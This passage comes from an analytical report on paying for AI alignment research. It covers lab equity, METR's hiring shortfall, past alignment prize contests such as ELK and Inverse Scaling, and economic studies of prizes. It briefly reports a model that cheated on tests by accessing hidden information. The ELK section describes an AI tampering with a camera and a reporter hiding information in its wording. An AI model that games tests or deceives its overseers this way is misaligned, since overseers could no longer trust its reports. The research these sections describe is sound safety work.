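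When people joined may also affect their pay more than the kind of work they do. Anthropic's outstanding options from 2023 and earlier had an average exercise price of 52 cents, and those it granted in 2024 averaged $1.30. In May 2024 it advertised an administrative job at $140,000 to $190,000 a year plus shares. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, told Reuters that early employees in very junior jobs should do better than people who joined in very senior ones just before the listing. Someone hired for that administrative job in 2024 may have made more from their shares than an alignment researcher hired in 2026. If a comparison of safety and mainstream staff ignored joining dates, differences in pay would partly reflect when each team hired.

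Annual pay figures can leave out the value of equity granted in earlier years. Anthropic's chief financial officer received about $720,000 in 2025, when he got no new shares, but his 14 million options from 2024 were worth roughly $1 billion at the expected listing price.

### Computing power and unreleased models

A frontier lab also gives its researchers the computing power to experiment on large models and access to unreleased models, which lets them study questions such as how the lab's newest model behaves when employees use it internally. A researcher who leaves may lose both, and a higher salary elsewhere cannot easily make up for them. In the break-even formula, this lowers B, the value of the work to her apart from money, even if she cares more about alignment than about her current project.

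Cash prizes do not solve this problem, because contestants need computing power before they can win the money to buy it. A funder could give promising teams computing credits in advance, which would be push funding. But it could not give them an unreleased model unless the company that owned the model agreed.

METR has some of this access by agreement. The major AI companies give it free computing credits, but no money, in exchange for help with testing their models, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. METR has tested at least one OpenAI model before its release and found that the model repeatedly cheated on difficult tests by accessing hidden information. It has also begun placing researchers inside frontier labs, where they investigate incidents and test how well the labs monitor their AI agents, as METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* explains.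 A researcher who moves from a lab to METR therefore gives up less access than one who leaves to compete for a prize at home. But the companies can withdraw their cooperation, and few other outside groups get as much.

### Why METR could not fill its jobs

METR thus offers a salary close to a lab's and better access than most outsiders have. In August 2026 Business Insider reported that METR still could not hire enough people. It had around 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. According to Business Standard's summary of the report, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said the problem was a shortage of talent, not money.

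A longer summary in Chinese, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), includes more of the interviews. Barnes said METR would ideally be many times larger and could raise the funds for that. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the talent shortage already limited which questions the team could study, especially about how models reason internally. He wanted the whole field to be ten times its size.

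METR has since secured commitments of about $71M over six months. Spent entirely on salaries, that would pay about 140 people its top advertised salary for a year, four times as many as it employed. METR raised this money despite refusing funds from frontier labs and their employees, including many of the people made rich by Anthropic's listing.

METR found too few suitable people at the salaries it offered, but this does not show that pay is unimportant to them. It might have found more at $2M and fewer at $250,000. METR acts as if pay matters. In *Member of Technical Staff, Research* (2026), posted in March, it offered $250,000 to $450,000 and was open to paying "much higher" for exceptional researchers. It later raised the range for the same job to $286,000–503,000, the figures in *Member of Technical Staff*. An older advertisement, for a job that may have been less senior, offered $158,000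 to $276,000. These increases do not show how much pay matters, since the labs were also paying more and METR was trying to grow.

A better explanation for lab employees is that METR's pay is still too low once shares are counted. Chris Painter, METR's president, said its pay was close to the companies' but didn't include shares. Someone with a large unvested award would therefore take a large pay cut by moving to METR. The average OpenAI employee's share award in 2025 was worth three times METR's top advertised salary. Matching that award for 35 people would cost $52.5M a year, so the $71M would last about 16 months even if METR spent nothing on salaries. If Hill's estimate is right, each of 598 Anthropic employees owns more than METR raised in those six months.

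But this doesn't explain why METR can't fill its jobs with people from outside the labs. A postdoc on $50,000 would earn almost six times as much at the bottom of METR's current range. People outside the labs have no unvested shares to lose, so either they don't apply, they prefer another offer, or they don't pass METR's tests.

Barnes's own explanation is that too few people can do the work. METR advertises for researchers who can turn a confusing question into a useful result, notice subtle flaws in a method and carry out machine-learning research at the frontier. It selects mainly through work tests, usually followed by a trial in person, and expects technical staff in its Berkeley office at least three days a week. Unlike OpenAI, which advertises for people with at least two years of work in AI safety, METR does not ask for any. It can therefore hire from mainstream AI research as well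 as from the roughly 600 people already in technical safety, most of whom it would have to hire from other safety employers. This makes the pool much larger, but many of the people in it who have worked on frontier models hold lab shares.

The last two explanations can therefore both be true. METR may find few qualified people at $503,000 because many others who qualify earn several times as much. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how many applicants pass METR's tests, how many of those refuse an offer, and whether they refuse because of pay. If few pass, a funder would do better to train people than to raise salaries, but higher salaries could help if many pass and then refuse.

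METR should be able to find some candidates inside the labs, where concern about AI risk is common. In July 2026 more than 1,300 frontier-lab employees signed an open letter warning that AI might be advancing faster than people can control it. Some of them may think they can do more from inside, and many may lack the skills METR needs. Painter thought more company staff might join if there were a clear system of regulation. One bill under discussion in the United States would require developers of large models to have outside safety audits, which METR might carry out. He expected the field to grow very quickly once governments or the industry set clear rules. If he is right, giving the work an official role would attract people METR can't attract with its current salaries.

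## The record of prizes for alignment research

Organisers have run several prize contests for alignment research since 2017. Entrants have not had to give up unvested shares, move to Berkeley or pass METR's work tests. No entrant is known to have left a mainstream AI job to compete, and the prizes would hardly have justified it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, paid out $274,000 in its 2022 contest, but divided it among 56 proposals.

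LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* lists the entries and awards for each round of the earliest contest. It gives the total as $50,000, but its figures add up to $60,000. The organisers of two later contests published their own totals.

| Contest | What entrants had to produce | Entries | Awards | Money paid | Organisers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, rounds 1 and 2 (November 2017 to April 2018) | Any technical, philosophical or strategic idea for alignment | over 40, then 37 | 6, then 5 | $15,000 each | More good entries than expected |
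| AI Alignment Prize, rounds 3 and 4 (April to December 2018) | The same | 12, then 10 | 2, then 4 | $10,000, then $20,000 | Good work, but too few entries to continue |
| ARC's prize for eliciting latent knowledge (January to February 2022) | A way to train an AI to report what it knows | 197 | 32 prizes, 24 honourable mentions | $274,000 | Many good proposals, mostly along lines ARC had already considered |
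| Inverse Scaling Prize (June to October 2022) | A task on which larger language models do worse | 99 | 11 | Third prizes only, the lowest of three tiers | Larger models can do worse, but the trend may reverse |

ARC and the organisers of the AI Alignment Prize both chose not to publish every entry, so outsiders cannot tell what jobs most of the losing entrants held or whether any worked at an AI company.

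### The AI Alignment Prize

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, two LessWrong writers, started the AI Alignment Prize in November 2017 with money from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded ARC. They set no particular problem, and both blog posts and papers could win. The third round, announced in April 2018, accepted anything published since January, so authors could win with work they had finished before the round began.

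In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) called the first round a success. They received over 40 entries, far more than they had hoped, and tripled the planned prize money of $5,000. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, won first prize for classifying the ways optimising for a measurable stand-in can defeat the real goal. He won again in the second round and shared a first prize in the fourth.

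Most of the money in the first two rounds went to people who already had research positions. Eight of the eleven awards, worth $25,000 of the $30,000, went to researchers at MIRI, the Foundational Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute or the Australian National University. The other three went to people without an affiliation. The second-round *Announcement* by Mowshowitz and Slepnev lists one winner connected to an AI company, Tom Everitt of the Australian National University and DeepMind. He and Marcus Hutter won for a paper about alignment, so this was not a case of someone leaving mainstream AI work.

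Alexander Turner came closer to being an outsider. In the discussion under the fourth-round announcement, a third-round winner who was evidently Turner said he was a student researching the computational design of molecules. He thought about AI in his spare time, on walks and in dull classes, for perhaps five to ten hours a week. His first idea was a method for limiting an AI system's side effects. After someone pointed out a serious flaw in it, he found a way around the flaw in about five hours of thinking on a flight, then spent another eight hours writing it up.

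This is roughly how a small prize is supposed to work under the contest model, since a student gives up some evenings but no salary. But Turner had developed the idea for an internship application to CHAI (2019), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and he was a former CHAI intern by the time he shared first place in the fourth round. He was already moving into alignment, and the internship probably influenced him more than the prize did.

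Entries fell by about three-quarters between the first round and the fourth and last, even though the last round stayed open for five and a half months and the first for only two. Over the same rounds, the share of entries that won rose from about 15% to 40%, and the prize money paid per entry rose from about $375 to $2,000. One reader argued that entries should level off, because each remaining entrant would have a better chance of winning. But entrants could not have known exactly how good their chances were, since they did not know how many others would enter, and in the first two rounds the organisers paid more than they had promised.

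In *Announcement*, their January 2019 post on the fourth round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the prize because of the decline. Slepnev thought novelty had attracted many early entrants. One reader who had almost given up after the second round suspected that others were discouraged because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could produce. Another thought amateurs disliked competing against professionals who already had funding.

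Slepnev doubted that more money would have helped. He thought nobody does good safety work for a chance at $5,000, and that ten times the money would mostly have attracted bad entries. He considered prestige a stronger incentive, but prestige falls as the number of entries falls. He also said the main burden was time, and admitted that he did not enjoy running a project that wasn't growing. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons within a month. Readers reminded him repeatedly, and one later searched his posts and could not find the write-up.

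### Eliciting latent knowledge

ARC set a much more specific problem, which it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In its example, an AI runs the security system of a vault containing a diamond. The owner watches through a camera, but a thief or the AI itself could tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there after it is gone. The AI can predict what the camera will show, so its internal calculations probably include information about any tampering. The problem is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions truthfully using those calculations.

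People can train the reporter only on cases they can check. In those cases, a truthful reporter and one that predicts what a person would believe give the same answers, so they get the same score. They differ only when the person is wrong, which is when the owner most needs the truth. Entrants had to propose a training method that would favour the truthful reporter.

Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for any strategy that survived all the counterexamples ARC had already described. Entries did not have to solve the whole problem, as long as the judges would need a new counterexample to defeat them. For example, some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers varied more. A reporter that predicts human beliefs gives the same answer whenever the camera shows the same picture, whereas a truthful one answers differently if the diamond is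 gone. But ARC had already pointed out that a dishonest reporter could vary its answers at random, so the best proposals of this type received honourable mentions worth $1,000.

Other entrants suggested rewarding the reporter for answers that help a second AI with some task. A dishonest reporter could pass information to the second AI through its choice of words, and ARC gave honourable mentions to proposals with that weakness. Some entrants prevented this by stripping out the wording and requiring answers to be consistent. To find a weakness in these proposals, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide information in claims about details nobody could check. ARC awarded them prizes because this assumption was substantially more pessimistic.

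This rule let the Alignment Research Center (ARC) pay for partial progress without waiting for agreement that anyone had solved alignment. ARC still admitted that many judging decisions were unclear, that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that it had probably made plenty of mistakes, which it had no time to correct.

None of the 32 prizes exceeded $20,000, and the average was about $7,800. Spread over all 197 proposals, the money comes to about $1,390 each, which is less than three hours' pay for a researcher who earns $1M a year. A strong entrant could do much better. Holden Karnofsky, a board member of the Alignment Research Center, submitted proposals that would have won $15,000 if he had been eligible, according to the center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. He estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours on them, much of which felt like leisure.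 That works out at $500 to $750 an hour, at least as much as the researcher on $1M a year earns, but only winners receive it, and for just a few days' work.

The contest produced fewer new ideas than one would expect from these numbers. The number and quality of proposals surprised ARC, and several contained arguments or counterexamples that were new to it. But most followed approaches ARC had already considered, and different entrants often arrived at the same ones. Critics of prizes warn about such duplication, though ARC lost little by it if it was mainly looking for people.

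In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Karnofsky wrote that the contest existed mostly to find researchers for ARC, which then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu. ARC worried that suitable people were not applying because they overestimated how much experience they needed. The contest let them find out whether they were suited to the work, since they could start from a few worked examples and ask naive questions. Karnofsky thought a technical background mattered a great deal but knowledge of alignment did not.

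For a contest with this purpose, the number of people it brought into the field matters more than the average quality of the proposals. ARC published totals for proposals and prizes but not for hires, and its list of first-round winners gives names and amounts but no employers. At least one person seems to have entered alignment research sooner because of the contest. A participant who had recently moved to Berkeley persuaded a friend to come there and work on the problem too. The friend stayed to train in technical safety and later became a research resident at Anthropic, where she worked on overseeing the reasoning of AI models. The participant thought the contest had sped this up considerably but did not know when the friend would otherwise have come.

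In that case the contest helped a frontier lab gain a safety researcher. A funder who mainly wants more alignment research would count that as a success, but the contest did nothing to draw staff out of mainstream AI jobs.

Another contest was even more explicitly meant for recruiting. *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER* offered winners a chance of a research job, and its organiser gave hiring as the main reason for the prize. The contest therefore worked as a long job test that also paid the successful candidates. ALTER is an alignment research nonprofit, and the organiser was evidently Vanessa Kosoy, who had won awards in the first two rounds of the AI Alignment Prize while at MIRI. She promised contestants no mentoring, partly because she wanted people who could work with little guidance.

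### Contests with results that anyone can test

The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize judged entries by measurement rather than the panel's opinion as far as they could. Language models usually improve as they get larger, but the organisers asked for tasks on which larger models do worse, because such tasks might reveal that ordinary training encourages behaviour people do not want. They tested each entry on models of different sizes, including several that entrants could not use beforehand, so that nobody could tailor a task to the models in the final test.

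The first round drew 43 submissions, four of which won third prizes, according to *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the organisers' post on the final results. The organisers then sent entrants reviews and test results and gave them time to improve their tasks. After the second round they awarded seven more third prizes, for a total of 11, one more than planned. They awarded none of the five second prizes and no grand prize. The post counts over 80 unique submissions to the contest. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), their paper on the contest, counts 99, probably because it includes improved versions of earlier entries.

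The paper traces the failures to four likely causes. For example, a model may repeat a memorised phrase when the instructions call for something else, or do an easier task that resembles the one it was given. People found many of the winning tasks easy. The organisers published the winning data for others to study, which made the prize useful even if it recruited nobody.

But the results did not stay valid for long. One winning task, called hindsight neglect, tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it turned out. Larger models did worse at it until OpenAI's GPT-4 reversed the trend, as a commenter noted under *Inverse Scaling Prize*. The organisers concluded in *Inverse Scaling* that such trends were a less reliable guide to larger models than people had thought. Even if a funder judges a prize like this fairly, the winning result may stop holding for the newest models within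 a year.

Several other contests from 2022 onwards set fairly narrow tasks. AI Alignment Awards ran $100,000 research contests on corrigibility and on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a different goal from the one its trainers intended. SafeBench offered prizes for benchmarks, or standard tests, of the safety of AI systems. A contest for students rewarded clear explanations of existing alignment research, and entrants from Berkeley and Harvard took the first two places. Most of its other awards were $250 or $500, which might matter to a student but not to an engineer at a lab.

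More recently, Jane Street and Dwarkesh Patel set a puzzle with $50,000 in total prize money, about two and a half weeks' pay for a typical frontier-lab researcher. *AI safety prizes* attributes some of the puzzle's appeal to the problem itself and recommends that future prizes also choose problems that are fun to work on. If people enter because they enjoy the problem, a larger prize might not attract many more of them.

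Prize money does not always go to technical work. Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, for essays about AI risk, paid first prizes of $50,000 and second prizes of $37,500. One first prize went to three writers who argued from market prices that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Their essay was about when AI might arrive rather than alignment research, yet the award was almost as large as the total the AI Alignment Prize paid over four rounds.

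### Paying people who would have done the work anyway

Everitt and Hutter's award in the second round of the AI Alignment Prize started a dispute over what the prize was for. A reader objected that their 67-page paper was already in progress, so the award could not have caused it. In a reply evidently from Christiano, the funder said he wanted people who do good alignment work to have plenty of money. Paying only for work the prize had caused would save him some money, he said, but every winner would then have to make it look as though the prize had made a difference, and it would become very hard to tell whether the prize really had.

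Others agreed that judges should reward the most useful work. One pointed out that a prize can raise the standing of alignment research even if the prize didn't motivate the winner, as long as people trust the judging. The objector accepted that a line was hard to draw but thought this paper was clearly on the wrong side. One of the organisers asked how a rule could exclude such cases, and nobody suggested a wording.

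The argument resumed when the prize closed. One reader said it had failed because it rewarded work that would have happened anyway and did not motivate additional work. He had lost interest after the first round because the winners seemed to be mostly established people, an impression two others shared. Another reader, who had not entered because he had a job and expected a winning entry to take about a month, went through the awards (he counted 16, but there were 17) and could not find a winner who had a full-time project outside alignment. Turner, who described doing his research in his spare time, was a partial exception.

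A defender of the prize agreed that paying established researchers for existing work is, taken alone, a waste of money, but he thought the benefit would come later. If a few people produce most of the valuable research, he argued, they will win the first rounds. Other capable people will then notice that good work reliably earns money, and will spend months learning enough to compete. He thought this could easily take more than a year, and wanted organisers to promise in advance to keep a prize going. Someone replied that such a promise would take a lot of both money and trust.

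The critics were right about who won, at least in the first two rounds, but wrong to assume that established researchers would have done all of the work without the prize. Garrabrant's winning classification had sat in his drafts for months, about a fifth written. He said he probably would not have finished it without the prize, and that finishing it led him to write his later posts. A second researcher, evidently Kosoy, said she would probably have published her essay on a mathematical research agenda much later or not at all, because she disliked publishing anything without substantial theorems. In both cases the prize led someone already working on alignment to publish more, rather than bringing a new researcher into the field.

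There is also some evidence that the prize influenced newcomers, though money does not seem to have been the reason. One reader commented on the post by Mowshowitz and colleagues that the prize had led him to put real effort into alignment for the first time. He was confident that the money was not the reason, and guessed that the prize had convinced him serious researchers wanted contributions from amateurs. Everitt, who already had a position in the field, also valued the recognition more than the money.

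Nobody has tested the defender's prediction. The AI Alignment Prize lasted 14 months and never guaranteed more than the next round. ARC's contest lasted less than two months, and the Inverse Scaling Prize lasted four. None gave an outsider reason to spend a year preparing. ARC's contest suggests that a large response need not take years, since it drew almost five times as many proposals as the most popular round of the AI Alignment Prize. ARC offered more money, a specific problem, worked examples and a possible job, and by 2022 more people were interested in alignment. Without the entrants' histories, nobody can tell how many were newcomers or which of these things attracted them.

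Another reader in the discussion proposed paying continuously for any work above a certain standard, minus whatever salary or grants the author had already received for it. This would direct the money to people without funding, and a productive researcher might eventually live on prizes alone. Another participant, apparently Slepnev, decided that a competition was wrong for beginners, who need gradual rewards rather than a single high-stakes chance. He suggested subsidising study and mentoring instead. Others warned that the field was already short of mentors, and that paying them more would draw them away from their own research.

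### The case for much larger prizes

Slepnev had said that only a "stupidly large sum" would make people work for a chance of money. By 2022 some funders were considering such a sum. Karnofsky had discussed a prize of about $1 billion, partly as a placeholder to show how far the idea could scale, and had tentatively indicated that funders might pay for it. In its quick study, Rethink Priorities assessed the proposal and was mildly in favour, provided that someone carried it out especially well.

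The study's central estimate was that a reasonably successful prize would add about 5% to the total hours ever spent on AI safety, which it put at 3.1 million. In its optimistic case, which it considered 5% likely, the prize would attract 1.75 million hours of work and increase that total by about half. This work would cost $570 an hour with a $1 billion prize, or $57 an hour with a $100 million prize if the smaller sum attracted as much work. These are rough guesses, because the study had no data on how many hours of work the alignment prizes had attracted.

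The central estimate of 175,000 hours is also modest, equal to about seven and a half weeks of full-time work by the roughly 600 technical safety staff of 2025. For $100M a funder could instead employ almost 200 people for a year at METR's top advertised salary and get nearly 400,000 hours. Salaries are the better option only if the funder can find 200 suitable people, and METR has struggled to find them on a smaller scale. A prize might reach people no funder would have thought to hire, and the funder keeps the money if nobody succeeds.

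Rethink Priorities gave a 70% interval of $10 million to $2 billion for the cost of a contest. At the low end, a sponsor would offer a $1 million prize as a trial and spend about $10 million on running the contest. Rethink Priorities also considered a suggestion to hold several $10 million contests, each for a different group, such as mathematicians, philosophers or machine-learning researchers. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had run smaller prizes, had found that participation depended heavily on whether a topic belonged to mainstream research. Rethink Priorities therefore suggested waiting until a well-cited paper had defined a problem before offering a very large prize for it.

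The study described the contest as somewhat risky. People who entered without understanding the dangers might discover ways to make AI systems more capable. The publicity might spread the belief that very powerful AI is close, which could attract people who want to build it. A badly chosen question would send many able people in the wrong direction and could strengthen the view among other AI researchers that alignment work is poor. If nobody won, the funder would save the prize money, but the field might look frivolous and recruiting might become harder. The study offered partial remedies for most of these risks, such as having respected machine-learning researchers endorse the contest, but it offered no reliable remedy for the risk of advancing AI capabilities.

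Marie Buhl, a colleague of the study's author, raised the objection most relevant to lab staff. She argued that a prize would only redirect existing work unless most participants were people not already working on alignment. But established computer scientists are already well paid and find it hard to change subject, and the people for whom a prize matters most may not be the best researchers. The known winners of the smaller contests were mainly alignment researchers and students, which fits her description but doesn't show who would compete for a prize thousands of times larger.

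No funder appears to have tried a prize on that scale. Funding for such projects shrank soon after the study was written, and its author added a note that Karnofsky's interest had become much more doubtful. In July 2026, *AI safety prizes* still treated a billion-dollar award as an idea for the future. It suggested that the newly rich staff of AI companies could endow one, using outside judges and published criteria to limit doubts about the source of the money. It also half-seriously proposed naming the prize after the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, and advised holding the money in an institution that was very unlikely to go bankrupt.

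By the break-even calculation, a cautious lab researcher would take unpaid leave to compete only for a prize of millions of dollars. Alignment prizes have been far smaller, and the largest single award ARC offered was $50,000.

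## Studies of prizes and grants in other sciences

Little is known about who entered alignment contests or what they would otherwise have done. Other fields have better records, which economists have used to study how scientists and inventors respond to money, but good evidence is scarce even there. Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that has run more than 100 prizes, found only a few studies that convincingly estimated what would have happened without the prize. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, a review by Rethink Priorities for Open Philanthropy, found just one study showing that inducement prizes affected the number of patents.

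Almost everyone in the studies below was an academic choosing a topic, a scientist choosing a first permanent job or an inventor with something to sell. None of the studies covers people who resign from jobs that pay $1M a year, so their results apply only indirectly to lab employees.

### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, lets many applicants propose their own projects. It also runs competitions, each with roughly $2–3M set aside, for research on topics it chooses, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, used these competitions to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies.

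Myers measured how closely each topic matched a scientist's earlier work and looked at who applied. If scientists consider a distant topic only when more money is available, their decisions show how much funding makes up for a given change of direction. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) put the price of a 30% change at roughly $4M, more than the NIH awards through any of its common grants. The abstract of his earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), measured change in standard deviations. Moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which he called a qualitatively small difference, took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1M a year. The abstract of the published paper, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), gives no figure but still describes the costs of switching as large. According to the American Economic Association's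 *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), closeness to past work mattered far more than money in the decision to apply.

The $4M is more than the budget of a typical competition, yet changes of 30% were common in the data, so the figure describes an average trade-off. The scientists who entered competitions on topics far from their own probably found the change easier than most would, or already wanted to make it.

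Myers estimated the grants' effects by comparing winners with similar losers. NIH reviewers assess an application alongside others in the same scientific area, but it competes for money with applications about the same disease. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances of funding because one disease has a tighter budget that year. Myers used such cases to show that the grants changed what scientists did. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years.

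Targeted grants may still be worth the extra cost, according to the published abstract, because they attracted more productive scientists.

Most of the $4M would pay for a laboratory's staff, equipment and materials rather than go to the scientist personally. The figure comes from a model of scientists' decisions about applying for grants, and nobody has tested it by offering scientists that amount. Changing subject may be easier in AI, because a machine-learning researcher who takes up alignment can keep using most of the same software and skills. But the scientists Myers studied kept their posts and salaries whether or not they won, while an AI lab employee who leaves for a grant gives up both.

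The estimate is most relevant to university groups. The British and Canadian government-backed grants for alignment were all far smaller than $4M. Unless computer scientists are far easier to redirect than biologists, grants of this size will mainly attract groups whose research already resembles alignment. These groups may relabel their existing work, but Myers's comparison suggests that funders can get some real change while the money lasts.

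Making a grant longer is unlikely to make up for making it smaller. In a survey experiment, researchers considered hypothetical grants whose size and length varied at random, and they were very unwilling to accept less money in return for more years. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Independent alignment researchers don't have tenure, so longer grants might not have that effect on them.

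### Prizes for better machines

The only study of inducement prizes and patents in the Rethink Priorities review is about farm machinery. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) uses the Royal Agricultural Society of England's records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from 1839 to 1939. The Society announced its prizes a year before each annual show, and its engineers tested the machines under working conditions. They tried out reapers during the harvest and measured the force needed to pull each plough.

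The economists sorted the machines into twelve categories and compared entries in each category from year to year. Doubling the total prize money brought in 7% more entrants, and each additional medal brought in 12% more. Offering twice as many cash prizes of the same average value increased entry by 23%, or by 33% according to the summary in Challenge Works. Raising the average value reduced entry slightly. A gold medal had the largest estimated effect, at 53%, but that estimate became much less certain when the economists accounted for the cash on offer in the same category.

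The contest model in the theory section predicts a much stronger response to money, with a doubled prize raising the number of entrants by about 41%. If doubling a prize raised the number by only 7% in alignment too, a prize ten times as large would attract only about a quarter more people. But the Society's cash prizes were small. They averaged about a third of the sale price of a single winning machine, and even the top prize of £500 would be worth about £37,000 today. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a prize were large enough to live on.

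Brunt and colleagues also counted patents, because entries can rise without more invention. From 1856 to 1872 the Society rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed three-year cycle. The fixed cycle matters because the prizes would look more effective than they were if the Society had picked machines that were already improving quickly. In those years a gold medal raised the number of patents in its category by 12–16%, while doubling the prize money raised it by less than 1%. Over the full century the economists found no clear effect on patents, so their main result depends on 17 years of data.

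Patent law may also explain some of the increase. Inventors who exhibited an unpatented machine had to apply for a patent within six months to keep their rights, so a show could lead someone to patent a machine he had already built. Patents also rose among inventors who did not enter the contests, which weakens this explanation. However, some of those inventors may have exhibited machines without competing.

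The study's most relevant test for alignment was whether the prizes drew inventors away from other work. During the rotation years 705 people entered the contests, 454 of them more than once, and 95 of these changed category. Brunt and colleagues found no sign that prizes influenced these changes, and concluded that the prizes had produced new inventions instead of diverting effort from other machines. This was good for the Society, but an alignment funder may want to divert effort, and the result gives little reason to expect that a prize would. With so few people switching, the test could have missed a modest effect. It also covered only moves between kinds of farm machinery, so a railway engineer who took up ploughs would not have counted as switching.

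Winners gained more from advertising the award than from the prize money. Established manufacturers complained in 1855 that the prizes were an "undue stimulus to competition". They objected to new rivals and do not seem to have worried about losing their own staff.

Inventors with better options sometimes ignored prizes. In *Prestige and Profit*, the economic historian Zorina Khan studied several thousand prizes from the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850. The society at first refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors had to choose between a prize and a patent. Those with commercially valuable inventions typically chose the patent. Someone who would have to leave a frontier lab to compete for an alignment prize faces a similar choice.

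### Modern contests and unusual entrants

The best evidence that prizes attract outsiders comes from spaceflight. The Ansari X Prize offered $10M for a privately built, reusable spacecraft that could carry people to the edge of space twice within two weeks. Luciano Kay studied this contest and a later $2M one for rocket-powered landers. According to Challenge Works' summary of his work, 18 of the 26 teams in the first contest did not traditionally work in the field. Most entrants in the second were small independent groups, some with members from software. The teams spent over $100M in the first contest and about $20M in the second, about ten times the prize money in each case.

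Kay had no comparison group, so some of this spending might have happened without the prizes. He concluded that the first contest sped up research already under way, while the second started work on a technology that nobody was actively developing. Publicity and credibility often mattered more to the teams than the cash. The teams could also expect customers, and the Ansari winner soon secured a $250M contract with Virgin Galactic, worth 25 times the prize. Investors would not finance alignment contestants on that scale unless labs or governments were likely to buy the result.

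Prize rules can be hard to write even when the goal is clear. The Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize offered $10M for clean cars that could travel over 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol and that a company could manufacture commercially, as MIT News reported. Murray, Stern and colleagues studied the contest in *Grand Innovation Prizes* (2012) through direct observation, interviews and surveys. They found that the specifications were more complicated to write than economic theory assumed, that the role of patents differed between theory and practice, and that theorists had largely overlooked the problem of governing the contest once it was running. The study did not estimate how many engineers the prize drew from other work. Its findings on rules are more useful here, because success in alignment is much harder to measure than energy use.

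According to Challenge Works, Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani analysed 9,661 online software contests to study how many people a contest should admit. When more people competed, the average entrant did worse, as theory predicts, but the chance that someone would find an exceptional solution rose. Average performance fell more on problems within a single area of knowledge, while the chance of an exceptional solution rose more on problems that drew on several. Alignment combines machine learning with mathematics and philosophy, so an alignment contest should probably admit many people. But the contests were not randomised, and the study did not measure what work people gave up to compete.

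A field experiment randomly divided 132 people who had signed up for a company-sponsored innovation contest into two equal groups. In one group a single winner would take all the money, while in the other several winners would share the same total. About a third of each group submitted a solution. Teams produced more novel solutions when there was a single prize, but people working alone did equally well under both schemes.

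This experiment is relevant to the suggestion that alignment funders should split a large prize into smaller ones so that cautious people can risk competing. Smaller prizes did not increase participation, and they may have made teams less adventurous. But everyone had signed up before learning how the money would be divided, and nobody had to give up a job, so the experiment could not show whether a better chance of winning would persuade a cautious person to enter.

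### Prizes for work already done

Recognition prizes can bring people into a field even though nobody has to compete for them. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, examined 405 prizes awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each award to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave them 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. They then matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same rate for ten years but had not been associated with a prize.

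Ten years after the award, the prizewinning topics had 40% more papers than the matched ones and 37% more new entrants. They also had 47% more of the discipline's most-cited scientists and kept 55% more of the people already working on them. Almost half of the new entrants were publishing for the first time, so many were young scientists choosing their first topic. In a subset of topics with NIH funding, differences in funding did not explain the growth.

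Jin and colleagues describe this as a correlation, not a causal effect. A committee may recognise that a topic is about to take off before its growth shows in the data, and the matching cannot rule this out. Software assigned papers to topics by analysing their text, and anyone who published on a topic for the first time counted as an entrant, so a scientist could enter a topic by describing familiar work in new terms. If an alignment prize had the same effect on the number of papers, some of the increase would probably come from researchers relabelling their usual work.

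Growth was greater when a prize belonged to a single discipline, rewarded recent research or included money, all of which a funder can choose. There may also be more room for a new prize in computing than in most sciences. *The missing Nobels* (Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule, 2026) ranked the 99 most prestigious international science prizes and found that computer science receives few of them for its size. A third of the 99 were created after 2000, so a new prize can become prestigious fairly quickly, although this seems to be getting more expensive. Only three are for early-career researchers, who might be the easiest to attract to alignment.

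A large award can also change how much the winner publishes and which topics they study. George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared winners of the Fields Medal, which goes to mathematicians aged 40 or under, with similarly accomplished mathematicians who did not win. The medallists published less afterwards but explored more new topics, as Agarwal and colleagues report. By contrast, winners of the John Bates Clark Medal, a prize for young economists in the United States, published more. Jin and colleagues report that prizewinners in general tend to move on to new topics.

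The Fields Medal comes with little money, so the medallists' freedom probably came from their reputation. This gives some support for inviting famous mathematicians into alignment, since they may be unusually willing to try something new. But Huawei's four medallists stayed close to their earlier research, and an interest in new mathematics may not extend to AI. A very large prize for alignment research could also give the winner the freedom to leave the field. A funder could reduce this risk by requiring the winner to spend part of the money on further alignment work. Only four of the 91 leading prizes that carry money place any conditions on how winners spend it.

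### Lower pay for scientific freedom

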